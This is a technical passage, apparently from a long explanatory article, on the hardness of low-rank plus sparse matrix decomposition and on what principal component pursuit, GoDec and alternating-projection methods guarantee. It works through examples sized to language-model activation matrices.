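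Gillis and Vavasis extend the hardness result to rank r by placing r copies of the hard matrix along the diagonal of a larger one, with zeros elsewhere. An optimal fit then consists of one rank-one piece per copy. The ratio of rank to matrix size stays the same, so this construction does not cover ranks close to the maximum. When r is one less than the smaller dimension of the matrix, the l1 problem reduces to fitting a single hyperplane, which linear programming can do in polynomial time. Gillis and Vavasis leave open whether the problem is hard when r is two less.

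### What approximation can still achieve

A solver might settle for a split whose error is at most some factor times the smallest possible error. *Low Rank Approximation with Entrywise ℓ1-Norm Error* (Song, Woodruff and Zhong, 2016) takes this approach to the l1 problem. Gillis and Vavasis report that it achieves a factor of log n times a polynomial in r, in time close to linear in the size of the matrix. If r is a constant, it achieves a constant factor in polynomial time.

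In *Approximation Algorithms for ℓ0-Low Rank Approximation*, Bringmann, Kolev and Woodruff (2017) gave what they believe is the first guarantee for the l0 count at ranks above one. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for every rank r, but it may return a matrix of rank about r·log(n/r), with up to about r²·log(n/r) times the smallest possible number of exceptions. For r = 24 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants, that is a rank of 200 and a factor of 4,800. If the best split has one exception per token, the bound is 480 million exceptions, which is more than the matrix's 230 million entries, so the guarantee is useless in this case. For rank one, they get a much better factor, just above 2, with an algorithm that doesn't need to read the whole matrix.

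The algorithm in *A PTAS for ℓ0-Low Rank Approximation* (Cohen-Addad, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gets as close to the best count as the user likes. It treats each row and each column as an unknown vector of r numbers, and an entry of M is correct if it equals the product of its row vector and column vector. If a row is correct in r columns whose vectors are known and independent, those r entries determine the row's vector. The algorithm therefore guesses a small core of rows and columns, solves for their vectors and extends the solution to the rest.

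Coming within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum takes time n raised to a power that is exponential in a polynomial in r/ε. If that polynomial were simply r/ε, then r = 24 and ε = 0.1 would give an exponent of 2^240. Cohen-Addad and colleagues say that the algebraic algorithms this method relies on quickly become impractical. They also prove that when r is part of the input, even achieving a factor of c log n is NP-hard for a small enough constant c. *Approximation Schemes for Low-Rank Binary Matrix Approximation Problems* (2018) treats binary matrices under two other definitions of rank, which use binary arithmetic or logical "or" in place of ordinary addition. One of its algorithms takes time proportional to the size of the matrix, but that time grows doubly exponentially with r and exponentially with a power of 1/ε.

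These guarantees limit the size of the error but not its location. In the film matrix, the rectangle of three films and all five users has four exceptions, which is within a factor of 4/3 of the best, but it puts the fifth user in a community they don't belong to. A good approximation factor is therefore little help to someone who wants to interpret individual exceptions.

### Exact answers when some quantity is small

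Another way to deal with NP-hardness is to use an exact algorithm whose running time is exponential only in a quantity that may be small. *Matrix Rigidity from the Viewpoint of Parameterized Complexity*, by Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, gives such an algorithm for deciding whether changing s entries can reduce a matrix to rank r. Its running time is 2^O(rs·log(rs)) times a polynomial in the size of the matrix, so it is exponential in the product of the rank and the number of changed entries.

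The algorithm first shrinks the matrix. In each of s + 1 rounds, it removes r + 1 linearly independent columns, or as many as remain if there are fewer. Any solution makes only s changes, so it leaves at least one of these s + 1 sets unchanged. That set must have fewer than r + 1 columns, because otherwise the rank would still be above r. Every leftover column is therefore a combination of the columns in that set and cannot raise the rank, so the algorithm discards the leftover columns. Doing the same with the rows leaves on the order of (rs)² entries. The algorithm then tries every placement of the s changes and uses algebraic methods to test whether suitable values exist.

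This is useful when a large matrix has only a few exceptions. With r = 24, the first step removes columns from a 100,000-token matrix only if there are fewer than about 4,000 exceptions, or one for every 25 tokens. At one exception per token, rs is 2.4 million. The running time probably cannot be made exponential in s alone, because the problem is W[1]-hard in s, which is the usual evidence that no such algorithm exists. It also cannot be made exponential in r alone unless P equals NP, because the problem is already NP-hard at rank one.

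The number of coordinates m can play the same role. In the binary rank-one problem, we can try all 2^m sets of rows, and for each set include exactly the columns where the entries of A in those rows have a positive sum. This takes about 2^m·mn steps, which is exponential in m but linear in the number of tokens n. With the four films, we would try 16 sets.

A similar result holds when whole tokens are exceptional. In *Refined Complexity of PCA with Outliers*, Fomin, Golovach and colleagues (2019) solve that problem in time n^O(m²), which is polynomial in n for any fixed m. They also show that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to m, even for a constant-factor approximation, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

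### Random inputs and hidden cliques

NP-hardness concerns arbitrary matrices, so it leaves open how hard the problem is for a typical one. *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012) makes this point about sparse PCA, the related problem of finding a principal direction with few nonzero coordinates. Matrices in statistics come from random samples, so the paper bases its argument on the planted clique problem, which researchers believe is hard on average.

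In the planted clique problem, each pair of n nodes is linked with probability 1/2, and then all the missing links are added between k randomly chosen nodes. The task is to find these k nodes, which form a clique, a group in which every node is linked to every other. Random graphs naturally contain cliques of up to about 2·log₂ n nodes. According to the review *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a planted clique can be identified if it is larger than this by any constant factor, but not if it is smaller by a constant factor. The known polynomial-time methods, however, need k to be of order √n. Between these two sizes, the clique can be identified, but nobody knows how to do it efficiently. Ignoring constants, this range runs from 22 to 48 nodes in a graph of 2304, and from 33 to 316 in a graph of 100,000.

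*Discussion* (2012), a comment on *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, points out that planted clique is a low-rank plus sparse problem. The clique is a rank-one block of ones, and the random links are the sparse part. Convex methods find cliques of size on the order of √n in a graph with n nodes, and the comment suggests that they may not be able to find smaller ones.

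*Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* (Chen, 2013) uses this connection to prove a theorem about splitting a symmetric n-by-n matrix in which each pair of mirror-image entries is exceptional with probability 1/3. Such a matrix can come from a planted clique graph if each link is deleted with probability 1/3. A link outside the clique is then present with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and a link inside it is missing with probability 1/3. So, apart from the diagonal, the graph's matrix is a block of ones with exceptions at the same rate everywhere.

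The incoherence parameters depend on the size of the clique. For a k × k block, μ₀ = n/k. Candès and colleagues also limit the entries of L after setting its nonzero singular values to 1. Chen writes this limit as √(μ₁r)/n, where μ₁ is a separate joint incoherence parameter. Setting the block's nonzero singular value to 1 makes each of its entries 1/k, so μ₁ = n²/k².

The rank-one theorem shows that if μ₀ is at least 12n/log n, no algorithm succeeds on all such problems with probability 1/2, because the data don't contain enough information. For the block, this means k is at most (log n)/12. The theorem also shows that if μ₁ is slightly larger than n, which means k is slightly smaller than √n, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds, assuming that planted clique is hard. Convex relaxation works when μ₁ is below n by a logarithmic factor, so a better polynomial-time method could not extend the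 range by much.

Joint incoherence can fail even when L spreads evenly over all rows and columns. One example is a matrix of similarities between n items that form r equal clusters, with 1 for items in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Here μ₀ = 1, the best possible value, but μ₁ = r. When r exceeds √n, each cluster has fewer than √n members and is as hard to find as a small clique. Chen concludes that separating such matrices from sparse exceptions is intractable in general, under a version of the assumption with r hidden cliques. This matters when splitting a matrix of similarities between tokens instead of the activation matrix itself.

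The evidence that planted clique is hard consists of years of failed attempts and proofs about restricted kinds of algorithms. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) cites a proof that a broad class called "statistical algorithms" cannot find cliques of order n^(1/2 − δ) for any δ > 0. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) describes other work finding that candidate solutions form separate clusters with nothing between them, which is a barrier for efficient algorithms. None of this shows that P ≠ NP would imply planted clique is hard, so the average-case results rest on an additional conjecture.

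### From hard matrices to activations

Unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails to find the best split for some matrices, though a model's activations may not be among them.

Gillis and Vavasis's hardness proof requires both dimensions of the matrix to grow, but a given layer has a fixed number of coordinates, and only the number of tokens grows. With m fixed, the search over sets of rows takes time linear in n, so the binary rank-one problem is formally easy. But the search is impractical for m = 2304, because 2^2304 has 694 digits. Their construction also tells us little about matrices of this size. With p chosen by their rule, a 2304-by-100,000 matrix can encode only graphs with at most five edges, which are small enough to solve MAX CUT by hand. A more compact reduction might fit larger graphs, but we can't tell from NP-hardness alone at what size a problem becomes difficult.

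The matrices in the proof also look nothing like a few shared directions plus rare exceptions. B has equal numbers of +1 and −1, so half the entries of its binary version are ones, and even the best rectangle removes few of these exceptions. For a graph with 100 nodes, more than 49 percent of the entries are still exceptions in the best split.

The problem can still be hard when the share of exceptions is small. Surrounding the hard matrix with enough rows and columns of zeros brings the share below any percentage we like, and the best rectangle is as hard to find as before. But L now occupies one corner of a large matrix, so it is far from incoherent, and the exceptions are concentrated in the same corner. Theorems that guarantee success exclude such matrices by requiring both parts to be spread out. In the planted clique problem, the exceptions are evenly spread and only L is concentrated,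 so it makes sense to check L separately. A pattern that a few tokens share on a few coordinates is more worrying than one that runs through the whole matrix.

The worst case can be much harder than the typical one, as Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2026) show in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*. They study how much of x can be determined from y = Ux + e, where U is a known matrix and e has at most q nonzero entries. This is the problem of splitting one token's activation when we already know the subspace of L. For arbitrary U, it is NP-hard to compute the part of x that can be determined for every such e. If the entries of U are independent Gaussian random numbers, a simple formula gives the answer. With 2304 coordinates and 24 directions, all of x can be determined if q is at most (2304 − 24)/2 = 1140, and none of it can if q is larger.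 The formula establishes whether x is unique but doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

Fomin, Golovach and Simonov (2020) complain in *Parameterized Complexity of PCA* that worst-case analysis in general often fails to explain why people can solve hard problems in practice. For interpretability, the practical danger is a solver that fails without warning, and the worst case does limit what a solver can prove about its answer. If every binary matrix had a short, quickly checkable proof that its best rank-one split has the fewest possible exceptions, then NP would equal its complementary class coNP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Unless the two classes are equal, a practical method for certifying splits must sometimes leave a gap between the split it returns and the bound it can prove, even when that split is the best one.

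## When does the convex method find the true split?

Minimising rank and the number of exceptions is NP-hard, but a closely related problem is not. Candès and colleagues replace the rank of L with its nuclear norm ‖L‖*, the sum of its singular values, and the number of exceptions with the l1 norm of S. Their method, principal component pursuit (PCP), is to

minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M.

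A computer can solve this problem to any desired accuracy in polynomial time for any matrix. Showing that the solution is the true split, meaning the L and S that produced M, requires a separate proof.

### Why sums can replace counts

The rank of L is the number of its nonzero singular values, so PCP makes the same change to both parts by adding up sizes instead of counting nonzeros. The sums are convex, which means that the total at the midpoint between two splits is never more than the average of their totals. If a split with a lower total exists anywhere, a small step towards it lowers the total, so a solver can't get stuck at a local minimum.

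A sum of squares is also convex, but it rarely produces exact zeros. Reducing an entry from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the sum of squares by only 0.0003, and reductions of the same size have less effect closer to zero. The sum of absolute values falls by 0.01, the same as when an entry shrinks from 100 to 99.99. Small entries and small singular values therefore go all the way to zero.

The sums still measure something different from the counts. Suppose M is zero except for a block in which k coordinates all have the value a on the same l tokens. Placing the block in L adds a√(kl) to the objective, and placing it in S adds λakl. PCP therefore puts it in L if kl is larger than 1/λ² and in S if kl is smaller, whatever the value of a.

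Candès and colleagues recommend λ = 1/√max(m, n). In a matrix with 2304 coordinates and 100,000 tokens, the method then puts the block in the low-rank part only if it covers more than 100,000 entries. A pattern on all 2304 coordinates must therefore appear in at least 44 tokens, and a pattern on ten coordinates in more than 10,000. In a square matrix of side n, a square block needs a side longer than √n, which matches the √n limit for planted cliques.

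### A certificate for the film matrix

PCP solves the 4-by-5 film example exactly. With λ = 1/√5, or about 0.447, the block of three films and four users plus three exceptions costs √12 + 3/√5 = 4.81. Putting everything in L costs 5.46, and putting everything in S costs 6.71. To rule out all the other splits at once, consider this matrix Q:

```
0.289   0.289   0.289   0.289  -0.224
0.289   0.289   0.289   0.289   0.447
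0.289   0.289   0.289   0.289  -0.224
0.447  -0.149  -0.149  -0.149   0.447
```

Let ⟨Q, X⟩ be the sum of the products of corresponding entries of Q and X. The largest singular value of Q is 1, so ⟨Q, L⟩ ≤ ‖L‖* for every matrix L. No entry of Q exceeds λ in absolute value, so ⟨Q, S⟩ ≤ λ‖S‖₁ for every S. Adding these bounds shows that ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁ is at least ⟨Q, M⟩ for every split M = L + S. Since M contains only zeros and ones, ⟨Q, M⟩ is the sum of the entries of Q at the positions of the 15 ones, which is 12 × 0.289 + 3 × 0.447 = 4.81. The split that takes the block as L attains this value, so no split has a lower one.

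Optimisation researchers call Q a dual certificate. Its slack also shows that no other split ties with the block. Away from the three exceptions, all its entries are strictly smaller than λ. If we subtract the twelve values of 0.289, the largest singular value of the remainder is 0.80, which is below 1. Candès and colleagues prove that this slack makes the PCP solution unique if the tangent spaces T(L) and Ω(S) meet only at zero, as they do here.

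For a general matrix, let UΣVᵀ be the SVD of L. The certificate must equal λ times the sign of S on the support of S, and its projection onto T(L) must be UVᵀ. Its entries off that support and its component orthogonal to T(L) must be small. Like μ(S) and ξ(L), these conditions don't depend on the singular values of L or the sizes of the exceptions. So without noise, an exception of 10,000 is no harder to separate than one of 0.1.

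### The theorem for randomly placed exceptions

Candès and colleagues prove that a certificate almost always exists if the exceptions fall at random. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- L satisfies the incoherence conditions with parameter μ₀, including the limit on single entries;
- the support of S is equally likely to be any set of s positions, though the values there can be anything;
- the rank of L is at most ρᵣ · min(m, n) / (μ₀ · (log max(m, n))²);
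- s is at most ρₛ · mn.

PCP with λ = 1/√max(m, n) then recovers L and S exactly with probability at least 1 − c · max(m, n)⁻¹⁰. The logarithm is natural, and ρᵣ, ρₛ and c are positive constants that the theorem does not specify. Only the positions of the exceptions are random, and L can be any fixed matrix that meets the conditions.

The user can set λ without knowing the rank or the number of exceptions. The proof relies on a certificate whose singular values must stay small, and one term of that certificate is λ times the matrix of signs of S. If a fraction ρ of the entries in the sign matrix are random signs and the rest are zero, its largest singular value is at most about 4√(ρ · max(m, n)). Multiplying by λ = 1/√max(m, n) gives 4√ρ, which doesn't depend on the size of the matrix.

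The proof builds the certificate in two pieces. The first must reproduce UVᵀ within T(L) using only positions without exceptions. The proof constructs it with David Gross's "golfing scheme", which covers those positions with about 2 log n random batches (for an n × n matrix). Each step takes the part of UVᵀ that is still missing, copies its values on one batch and scales them up. Because L is incoherent, a random batch represents the whole matrix well, so each step shrinks the error by at least a constant factor. After the last step, the error is at most 1/n² of its original size.

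The second piece equals λ times the signs of the entries of S on the support of S. It has the smallest sum of squares of all the matrices that meet this condition and are perpendicular to T(L). Adding it to the first piece does not change that piece's component in T(L), because the second piece is perpendicular to T(L).

This argument needs random signs, which activations are unlikely to have. Candès and colleagues remove the requirement by showing that if PCP solves a problem, it also solves that problem after any of the exceptions are deleted. A problem with fixed signs can be treated as one with random signs and some exceptions deleted, so the theorem also holds for fixed signs, at half the permitted fraction of exceptions.

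The proof gives a rough estimate of ρₛ. It requires the second piece to have singular values below 1/4, and the bound on them is 4√ρ, so ρ must be below 1/256. Halving this for fixed signs gives 1/512, or 4.5 exceptions per token when m = 2304, though a sharper proof could allow more.

### The rank bound for 2304 coordinates

For m = 2304 and n = 100,000, the rank bound before constants is

2304 / (log 100,000)² = 2304 / 132.5 ≈ 17.4.

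We still have to multiply by ρᵣ and divide by μ₀, which is at least 1. The theorem covers a low-rank part of rank 24 only if ρᵣ/μ₀ is at least 1.38. If ρᵣ were 0.1 and μ₀ were 2, the bound would be 0.87, and the theorem would not cover even a rank-1 part.

Collecting more tokens makes the bound worse. Before constants, it is 38 for a random sample of 2304 tokens and 8.9 for ten million, because the number of coordinates limits the numerator while the logarithm in the denominator keeps growing. This doesn't mean that extra tokens make the directions harder to find.

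Simulations by Candès and colleagues suggest PCP does much better than this. They multiplied two random Gaussian matrices to make a square L whose rank was 5 percent of its side length, then added or subtracted 1 at a random 10 percent of positions.

| Side of matrix, n | n/(log n)² | Rank that PCP recovered | Relative error in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.9 | 25 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 21.0 | 50 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
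| 2,000 | 34.6 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3,000 | 46.8 | 150 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

PCP recovered the correct rank and the correct number of exceptions every time. The ranks are two to three times the bound with constants left out, and the share of exceptions is about fifty times the 1/512 that the proof allows. The theorem's conditions are only sufficient, so PCP may easily recover a rank of 24 in a language model layer even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. However, these tests used random Gaussian factors, which produce a very evenly spread L, the favourable case.

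They also mapped the combinations of rank and sparsity at which PCP succeeds, with ten trials each on 400-by-400 matrices. The region of success looked slightly larger when each exception had the same sign as the entry of L beneath it than when the signs were random, even though matching signs might seem to disguise the exceptions. In a third experiment, they left out the corrupted entries and gave the solver their positions. It then succeeded over a much wider range of combinations, so a researcher who already knows where some of the exceptions are has good reason to use that information.

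### Exceptions in arbitrary positions

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a recovery theorem with no randomness in it. If μ(S)ξ(L) < 1/6, PCP returns exactly L and S for every λ between

ξ(L) / (1 − 4μ(S)ξ(L)) and (1 − 3μ(S)ξ(L)) / μ(S).

The condition is six times stricter than the one that ensures the tangent spaces intersect only at zero. But it covers every arrangement of exceptions that satisfies it, including one that an adversary picked after seeing L. It also doesn't need the separate limit on the individual entries of UVᵀ.

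In the 2304-by-100,000 example with rank 24, ξ(L) is at least 0.102, so μ(S) must be below 1.63. A coordinate with k exceptions makes μ(S) at least √k, so no coordinate can have more than two. That allows at most 4,608 exceptions among 100,000 tokens, or about one for every 22 tokens. Candès and colleagues note that the permitted fraction shrinks towards zero as the matrix grows, even when the rank stays fixed. Their theorem allows a constant fraction by assuming that the exceptions are in random positions, but it does not guarantee recovery for any particular arrangement.

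The gap between the two theorems matters if exceptions cluster in a few coordinates. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Robust Principal Component Analysis and Its Variants* (Ma and Aybat, 2018) mentions an intermediate analysis by Zhang, Zhou and Liang, which still treats exceptions as random but allows them to be more likely in some entries than in others.

The two theorems also differ in how they set λ. The range above depends on μ(S) and ξ(L), which the user doesn't know, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest solving PCP for many values of λ and looking for a range over which the answer stays the same. This check is easy to run on real data, and a split that changes with every small change in λ is unreliable. A stable split can still be wrong, because the extreme answers that put everything in S or everything in L are also stable.

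### Noise in every entry

The theorems so far assume that M = L + S exactly, with no noise. Stable PCP assumes that M = L + S + N, where N contains small errors in all the entries. It minimises the same objective as PCP but lets L + S differ from M, as long as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M − L − S is at most δ, which the user chooses as a bound on the size of N.

Ma and Aybat report that under conditions like those of the exact theorem, the squared errors in L and S add up to at most C · mn · δ², for some constant C. When δ is zero, recovery is exact. For realistic noise, though, the bound is very weak. In the running example √(mn) is about 15,200, so the total error could be 15,200 times the noise, ignoring the constant. If the noise were 1 percent of the size of M, the bound would allow an error 152 times the size of M. Setting both L and S to zero would usually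 give a smaller error. The bound shows that a tiny amount of noise can't ruin the split, but it doesn't justify interpreting small entries of S.

In practice, many solvers add a penalty on the squared mismatch instead of imposing a limit. The right weight for this penalty depends on the noise level, which is unknown for activations. Deng, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Alternating minimization for square root principal component pursuit*, study a version from earlier work that avoids the problem by leaving the mismatch unsquared:

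minimise ‖L‖* + ‖S‖₁/√max(m, n) + √(min(m, n)/2) · ‖M − L − S‖,

where the last term is the root of the summed squares. For the running example, the two weights are 0.0032 and 33.9. If we double M, L and S, all three terms double, so the best split simply doubles and the weights remain right. A squared mismatch would quadruple, and the user would have to choose a new weight.

The recovery error is still of order √(mn) times the noise, so the method removes a tuning step without giving a stronger guarantee. Deng, Li and Zhang give a faster solver that updates S and L in turn, with an explicit formula for each update and no step size to choose. They also show that the same minimisation protects against the worst case within a set of small disturbances to the measurements. This justification doesn't require incoherence or random positions, which they say are often violated or hard to verify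 in applications. But it concerns how well L + S fits the data, so it doesn't imply that L and S are the true parts.

### Exceptions that fill whole tokens

The theorem of Candès and colleagues assumes that the nonzero entries of S are in random positions. Such positions almost never fill a column, so the theorem doesn't help when a few tokens are exceptional in all their coordinates. Outlier pursuit, a variant of PCP for this case, replaces ‖S‖₁ with the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the columns of S. This penalty pushes whole columns to zero but doesn't favour zeros within the remaining columns.

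The weight λ again determines what counts as shared. Suppose t tokens have the same activation, of length a, and all other columns are zero. Placing them in L adds a√t to the objective, while placing them in S adds λat, so they belong in L once t exceeds 1/λ². With λ = 0.05, a direction must appear in more than 400 tokens to count as shared.

Even a perfect solver can recover only the subspace of L and the list of exceptional tokens, since the data can't determine how much of an exceptional token's activation is shared.

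The number of exceptional tokens must also be small compared with n/r. For example, suppose 100,000 tokens fall into 25 groups of 4,000, and each group has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Any 24 groups form a rank-24 matrix, with the remaining 4,000 tokens as exceptions, so there are 25 equally good splits. If 4 percent of tokens may be exceptional, no method can guarantee finding the right split at rank 24 unless it assumes something more about the exceptions. Random exceptional columns are less of a problem because they don't line up along a shared direction.

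### When plain PCA already finds the signal

Ordinary PCA takes much less computation than PCP, and it may be good enough if the shared pattern is strong. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2025), in *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference*, calculate how strong the pattern must be for PCA to detect it. They start with a large symmetric sparse matrix of side N and add a rank-one signal (θ/N)xxᵀ, where θ is the signal strength and the entries of x are random with mean 0. PCA detects the signal if the leading eigenvector of the sum points partly along x.

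They obtain exact formulas when every row of the sparse matrix contains c ones, at random positions, and zeros elsewhere. If the entries of x have variance 1, the leading eigenvector detects the signal when

θ > c(c − 2)/(c − 1).

Each row of the sparse matrix sums to c, so the all-ones vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue c. The signal must be strong enough to displace this vector as the leading eigenvector. For c = 4, this happens when θ passes 2.67, where the squared cosine between x and the leading eigenvector jumps from 0 to 0.6.

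Below the threshold, the signal still appears in the second eigenvector when θ is above (c − 2)/√(c − 1), which is 1.15 for c = 4. The gap between the two thresholds widens as the sparse part becomes denser. With c = 100, the signal appears in the second eigenvector from θ = 9.8, but in the first only from θ = 99. Someone who looks only at the first principal component could therefore miss a shared direction that is visible in the second.

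PCA's answer is only approximate, even above the threshold. At θ = 10 and c = 4, the squared cosine is 0.96, and it approaches 1 only as θ grows without limit. The exact recovery theorem for PCP has no such threshold because it doesn't depend on the singular values of L. PCP should therefore have the greatest advantage when the shared pattern is weak, as long as there is very little dense noise.

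Adomaityte and colleagues derive these formulas with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but the results agree well with eigenvectors computed from simulated matrices. The analysis covers one direction in a symmetric matrix with a fixed average number of exceptions per row. Such a matrix is closer to a matrix of similarities between tokens than to the activation matrix, so the thresholds don't apply directly to activations.

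### The cost of a run

General-purpose convex solvers are far too slow for activations. Candès and colleagues say that interior-point methods can typically handle matrices only up to a side of about 100, because each step takes on the order of n⁶ operations. They instead use an alternating method that keeps a running correction matrix, initially zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the SVD of M − S plus the correction, and lower every singular value by a threshold τ, stopping at zero. The result is the new L.
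2. Take M − L plus the correction, and move every entry towards zero by λτ, stopping at zero. The result is the new S.
3. Add the remaining mismatch, M − L − S, to the correction.

Steps 2 and 3 take a few operations per entry, so the SVD takes most of the computing time. For a 2304-by-100,000 matrix, a full SVD takes about m²n = 5 × 10¹¹ operations, times a modest constant. But step 1 needs only the singular values above τ. Candès and colleagues observed that the number of these is often no larger than the rank of L, in which case a partial SVD is enough. With 24 directions, one pass of a partial SVD takes about mnr = 5.5 × 10⁹ operations, roughly a hundred times fewer. The solver also has to store several matrices the size of M, each taking 0.9 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

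The number of iterations is harder to predict. Ma and Aybat list an accelerated gradient method for the version with a squared penalty. After k iterations, its objective value is provably within a constant times 1/k² of the minimum. They list a convergence proof for the alternating method, but no rate. A natural extension of this method to stable PCP updates L, S and N in turn. It usually works well, but Ma and Aybat warn that three-block methods of this kind don't always converge.

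The simulations by Candès and colleagues needed only 16 or 17 partial SVDs regardless of matrix size, and the largest took about three minutes on a 2009 desktop computer. An airport surveillance video with 25,344 pixels and 200 frames took 806 iterations and about 43 minutes. They suggest the video may have needed more iterations because real data can deviate slightly from the exact low-rank plus sparse model. The theorem also didn't guarantee success on the video, because the pedestrians form connected shapes instead of scattered pixels, but the background and moving figures still looked well separated.

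## What do the faster iterative methods guarantee?

A PCP solver can be slow because its intermediate low-rank parts may have a much higher rank than the final one, in which case a partial SVD saves little computation. *Non-convex Robust PCA* (Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues, 2014) reports a run with n = 2000 in which the final L had rank 10 but an intermediate L had rank 800.

Faster methods keep the rank at or below a limit that the user sets. The allowed matrices then no longer form a convex set, because the midpoint between two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. As a result, a solver that only moves to better neighbours can stop at a poor split.

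### Four meanings of "converges"

A claim that one of these methods converges can mean four different things:

- the objective decreases at every step;
- the iterates converge, so that L and S settle down to fixed matrices;
- the limit is a local optimum, which no small change can improve;
- the limit is the true L and S.

The objective can decrease while the iterates diverge, as in the 3-by-3 example of Tanner and colleagues.

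The iterates can also converge to a point that isn't a local optimum. Suppose we use gradient descent to fit a product uv to the number 1 by minimising (uv − 1)². Starting from u = 1 and v = −1, small steps move both numbers towards zero at the same speed. The objective falls from 4 to 1 as the iterates converge to u = v = 0. But increasing both numbers slightly from there would lower the objective, whose minimum is 0.

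### A local minimum with error 23.3

Gillis and Vavasis show how far a local optimum can be from the best answer. They fit a rank-one matrix L = xyᵀ to a 6-by-6 matrix of signs and add up the absolute errors. The fits and errors that they report determine the matrix, up to the order of its rows and columns:

```
 1   1   1   1   1   1
 1   1   1   1   1   1
 1  -1  -1  -1   1   1
-1   1  -1  -1   1   1
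-1  -1   1  -1   1   1
-1  -1  -1   1   1   1
```

One fit has x = (1, 1, t, t, t, t) and y = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1/t, 1/t), where t = √½. It is a local minimum with an error of 23.3. The best fit has x = (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) and y = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1), with an error of 16.

The two fits give very different splits. The local minimum leaves 20 exceptions, while the best fit leaves 8. At the local minimum, every entry of L is positive, so all six rows look like versions of one pattern. In the best fit, the first two rows are the exact opposite of the other four.

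A solver that updates one number at a time can get stuck even earlier. For any t between 0.5 and 1, changing a single entry of x or y can't lower the error, although moving all the t's together towards 0.707 would. At t = 0.6, for example, such a solver has converged with an error of 23.5, but the point it has reached isn't a local minimum.

Gillis and Vavasis warn that these methods are sensitive to the starting point and suggest starting from the truncated SVD. For this matrix, that suggestion doesn't determine a unique starting point, because the two largest singular values are both √12 and many rank-one SVD fits are equally good.

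### GoDec

GoDec, a method by Zhou and Tao, takes a fixed rank r and a fixed number of exceptions s. Ma and Aybat describe its basic version, which repeats two steps to minimise the squared size of M − L − S:

1. Set L to the best rank-r approximation of M − S.
2. Set S to the s largest entries of M − L, and to zero elsewhere.

This works well on the 4-by-5 film matrix with r = 1 and s = 3. If S starts at 0, the first L is the SVD answer, which is off by 0.83, 0.60 and 0.50 at the three altered entries and by at most 0.44 at the others. The second step therefore picks the three altered entries as the exceptions. After the next SVD, the largest error at the other entries falls to about 0.17, and L approaches the block of ones.

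If the entry in row 4, column 5 is 1000 instead of 1, the first SVD uses its only direction to fit that entry almost perfectly, so little of it remains in M − L. The second step picks three of the twelve ones in the block instead. The solver stays at this split, with a squared error of about 9, although a split with no error exists. The size of an exception doesn't affect whether PCP without noise succeeds, but it can affect whether GoDec does, because it changes the starting point.

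Each step minimizes the squared error exactly over one part while holding the other fixed, so the error never rises. Ma and Aybat report a proof that the iterates converge to a local minimum if they start close enough to an exact split. The user doesn't know where the exact splits are, so they can't check whether the start is close enough. The proof also gives no rate of convergence and doesn't relate the limit to the true L and S.

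Step 1 takes most of the time, so GoDec replaces the SVD with an approximation based on random projections from both sides of the matrix. *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (Erichson, Voronin and colleagues, 2016) explains a simpler one-sided version. To find 24 directions, we could form 34 random mixtures of the 100,000 tokens, find perpendicular axes for the space they span, and project the data onto those axes. An ordinary SVD of the resulting 34-by-100,000 matrix then gives the directions. The ten extra mixtures reduce the chance of missing a direction.

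This works best when the singular values drop quickly after the 24th. If they don't, Erichson and colleagues recommend multiplying by M and its transpose a few more times before choosing the axes. Three such rounds raise the singular values to the seventh power, so if the 25th was 90 percent of the 24th, it becomes 48 percent. Each round requires extra passes over the data. With an approximate SVD, the argument that the error never rises doesn't automatically hold.

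### Alternating projections

The method of Netrapalli and colleagues, AltProj, also alternates between L and S, but it removes the largest entries before the first SVD and raises the rank gradually. It works as follows:

1. Move every entry of M that is at least βσ₁(M) in absolute value into S, where σ₁(M) is the largest singular value of M and β is a setting discussed below.
2. Starting with k = 1, set L to the best rank-k approximation of M − S.
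3. Set S to the entries of M − L whose absolute value is at least a threshold ζ, and to zero elsewhere.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 while lowering ζ, then raise k by one. Stop after rank r, or earlier if the next singular value is negligible.

At iteration t of stage k, the threshold is

ζ = β(σₖ₊₁ + σₖ/2ᵗ),

where the σ's are singular values of the current M − S. If the threshold is too low, errors in L pass for exceptions. If it is too high, real exceptions stay in M − S and tilt the next L.

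This schedule provably avoids both problems. Suppose the entries of S are currently wrong by at most a. Each row and column has few wrong entries, so together they change the singular vectors only slightly, and the incoherence of L spreads that change thinly over the matrix. Each entry of L is then wrong by less than 2 percent of a, plus a contribution from the directions that L doesn't yet include. The threshold always stays above this total, so only true exceptions enter S, with smaller ones entering as σₖ/2ᵗ shrinks.

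Eventually σₖ₊₁ dominates the threshold, and the method has to add another direction to make further progress. Starting directly at rank r would not work well if the singular values differ greatly. For example, if σ₁ = 1000 and σ₂₄ = 1, the exceptions that survive the first threshold could be large enough to swamp the 24th direction.

Netrapalli and colleagues prove that AltProj finds the true parts under three conditions:

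- L has rank at most r;
- L is incoherent with parameter μ, where μ² plays the role of μ₀ in the earlier bounds on pᵢ and qⱼ;
- at most a fraction 1/(512μ²r) of the entries in each row and each column of S are nonzero.

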